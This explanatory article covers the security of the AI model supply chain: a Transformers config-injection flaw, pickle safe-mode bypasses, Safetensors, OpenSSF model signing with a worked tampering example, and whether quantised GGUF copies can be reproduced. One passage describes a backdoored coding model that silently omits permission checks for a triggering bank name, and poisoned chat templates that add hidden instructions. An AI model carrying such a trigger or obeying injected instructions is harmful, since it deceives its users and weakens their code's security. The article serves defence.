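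CVE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026) lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected and gives a severity of 7.8. Pluto Security says the flaw affects only versions from 4.56.0 up to the fix, and only on machines with the optional `kernels` package. Its account is more detailed and probably right, since the code that loads these repositories for attention first appeared in 4.56.0. Either way, upgrading to version 5.3.0 or later fixes the flaw. CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 26 May 2026.

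People downloaded vulnerable versions of Transformers about 232 million times while the flaw was open, but that number greatly exaggerates the exposure. The 1.7 million downloads of `kernels` in the same period, 0.7% as many, are a more relevant measure. Neither figure is a count of machines, and ready-made container images can include `kernels` without a new download.

The fix makes Transformers ignore the field and a similar one when it reads `config.json`. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` for optimised code from outside Hugging Face's official collection. The second change is more useful because it applies however the repository's name gets into the settings.

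Hugging Face released the fix ten days after the first report, but the CVE record did not appear until 81 days later. Until then, the only public notice was a line in the release notes that mentioned a "security vulnerability" without giving its severity. Nearly three months after the fix, about 23% of weekly downloads were still of vulnerable versions.

Other safe modes have failed too. PyTorch's `weights_only=True` option is supposed to stop pickle files from running code, but an April 2025 advisory described a file that could get past it (CVE-2025-32434). Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes another flaw in Transformers that let a malicious model run code when a user converted it to a different format. It therefore makes sense to load unfamiliar models in a container without credentials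 or internet access.

### Safe formats and altered weights

A Safetensors file contains a short description of the weights followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory without executing any instructions from the file. This removes the main danger of pickle, though a bug in the loader could still be exploitable. The format doesn't protect against malicious custom code or a malicious `config.json`, which are separate files.

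The weights can still be harmful. An attacker could retrain a coding model to leave out a permission check whenever a file mentions a certain bank, and to write normal code otherwise. The altered weights would still be a valid Safetensors file, and a malware scanner would find nothing. A few test questions would be unlikely to reveal the change.

The template that turns a conversation into text for the model is another target, because an attacker could use it to add hidden instructions to every prompt. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers who sign only the weights leave files like this template unprotected.

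### How model signing works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) covers the whole set of files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, introduced it in June 2025, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain the format. For a model with files *f*₁ to *fₙ* at the paths *p*₁ to *pₙ*, it works like this:

1. The publisher computes the digest of every file and lists each path with its digest:

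   *M* = {(*p*₁, H(*f*₁)), …, (*pₙ*, H(*fₙ*))}

2. The publisher signs this manifest, σ = Sign(*sk*, *M*), and stores the signature and manifest in a separate file. The model's own files don't change.
3. The signature comes with evidence of who made it. This can be a certificate from a company's own CA, a plain public key, or a short-lived Sigstore certificate that names an email address or a workflow.
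4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature and the signer's identity. It then computes the digest of every downloaded file and compares the results with the manifest. A changed, missing or additional file should cause an error.

The user has to know whose signature to expect before checking it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, puts the steps in this order. Users shouldn't copy the expected signer's identity from the model's download page, since an attacker may have changed the page.

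Rollback attacks work on signed models as they do on signed updates. Kliukovkin (2026) notes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that an attacker who controls the storage can also substitute a different model signed by the same publisher. The client should therefore check the model's name and version as well as its signature.

### One replaced file under four checks

Suppose modelhost/summary-7b consists of three files. An attacker replaces the weights and leaves the other two alone.

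| File | Digest of the original | Digest after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | 3f8a… | 3f8a… |
| `tokenizer.json` | b27c… | b27c… |
| `model.safetensors` | 91d0… | 5e44… |

The result depends on the check and on whether the attacker has only the publisher's hub login or controls the hub itself.

| Check | Attacker has the publisher's login | Attacker controls the hub |
|---|---|---|
| None | The altered model loads | The altered model loads |
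| Unsigned digest on the download page | The altered model loads, because the attacker changes the digest to 5e44… | The same |
| Fixed revision | The original model loads | The altered model loads, unless the client recomputes the digests in the commit |
| Signed manifest | The client rejects the model | The client rejects the model |

With the signed manifest, the client computes the hash 5e44… for the weights, but the manifest lists 91d0…. If the attacker edits the manifest, its signature becomes invalid. If the attacker signs it again with another key, the new signature has the wrong identity. As with sign-c, the client also has to treat a missing signature as an error.

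This assumes that the publisher's signing key is separate from the hub login. OpenSSF has proposed that hubs sign models automatically at upload, check the signatures and show the result. That would be convenient, and it would detect later changes to the files. But someone who stole the publisher's login could upload an altered model and get a valid signature for it.

A fixed revision and a signature complement each other because the revision excludes older signed versions, while checking the signature reveals when a hub returns the wrong files.

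### Who signs and who verifies

A few large publishers sign their models. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and IBM signs models in its Granite family. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too.

Most models are on Hugging Face, where signing is optional. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face supported signed Git commits but had no stated policy on signing. Hugging Face hosted more than 590,000 models at the time and now has over a million. There appears to be no published count of how many are signed.

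Verification by default is even rarer. The usual `from_pretrained()` call and `ollama pull` don't check a publisher's signature. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to install a separate tool and run a command that names the expected signer. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that enforcement at download was still manual, even for NVIDIA's signed models. An add-on for the container system Kubernetes can verify signatures automatically, but only for workloads an administrator has marked.

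Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes. In his tests, computing the digest of a 140-gigabyte model during the download added less than 0.1% to the download time. Computing it afterwards added 53%, raising the total from 37 to 57 minutes, because the computer had to read the whole file again. He didn't measure how long it takes to check signatures. As of July, the KServe community was still reviewing the proposal.

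### Signed originals and converted copies

A publisher's signature on a model may not help people who run models at home, because they often download a quantised copy that the signature doesn't cover. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. The copies are usually in the GGUF format, which Ollama also uses, and often come from someone other than the original publisher.

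The person who converted the file could sign the copy, but the signature would show only who published it, not that it came from the signed original. To confirm its origin, someone has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bytes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly. The compiler settings and processor type were always missing, partly because GGUF has no field for them.

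Some of the files can still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four repositories that described their conversion unusually well. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After working out two missing settings, including a compiler setting that affects rounding, they exactly reproduced seven of the eight files they tested. In their tests, different computers produced identical files when they used the same value for the compiler setting. Standardizing that value would lower the model's measured quality by only 0.06%.

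Measuring how much a copy differs from one's own conversion is a weaker test. Rounding differences can hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, and a carefully targeted change went undetected. Repeating the conversion also can't detect an original designed to behave well at full precision and badly after quantisation.

Users who need more certainty can download the signed original, verify it and convert it themselves with llama.cpp, the free program used to make most GGUF files. They need enough disk space for the full-size model, which is roughly 14 gigabytes for 7 billion weights at 16 bits each.
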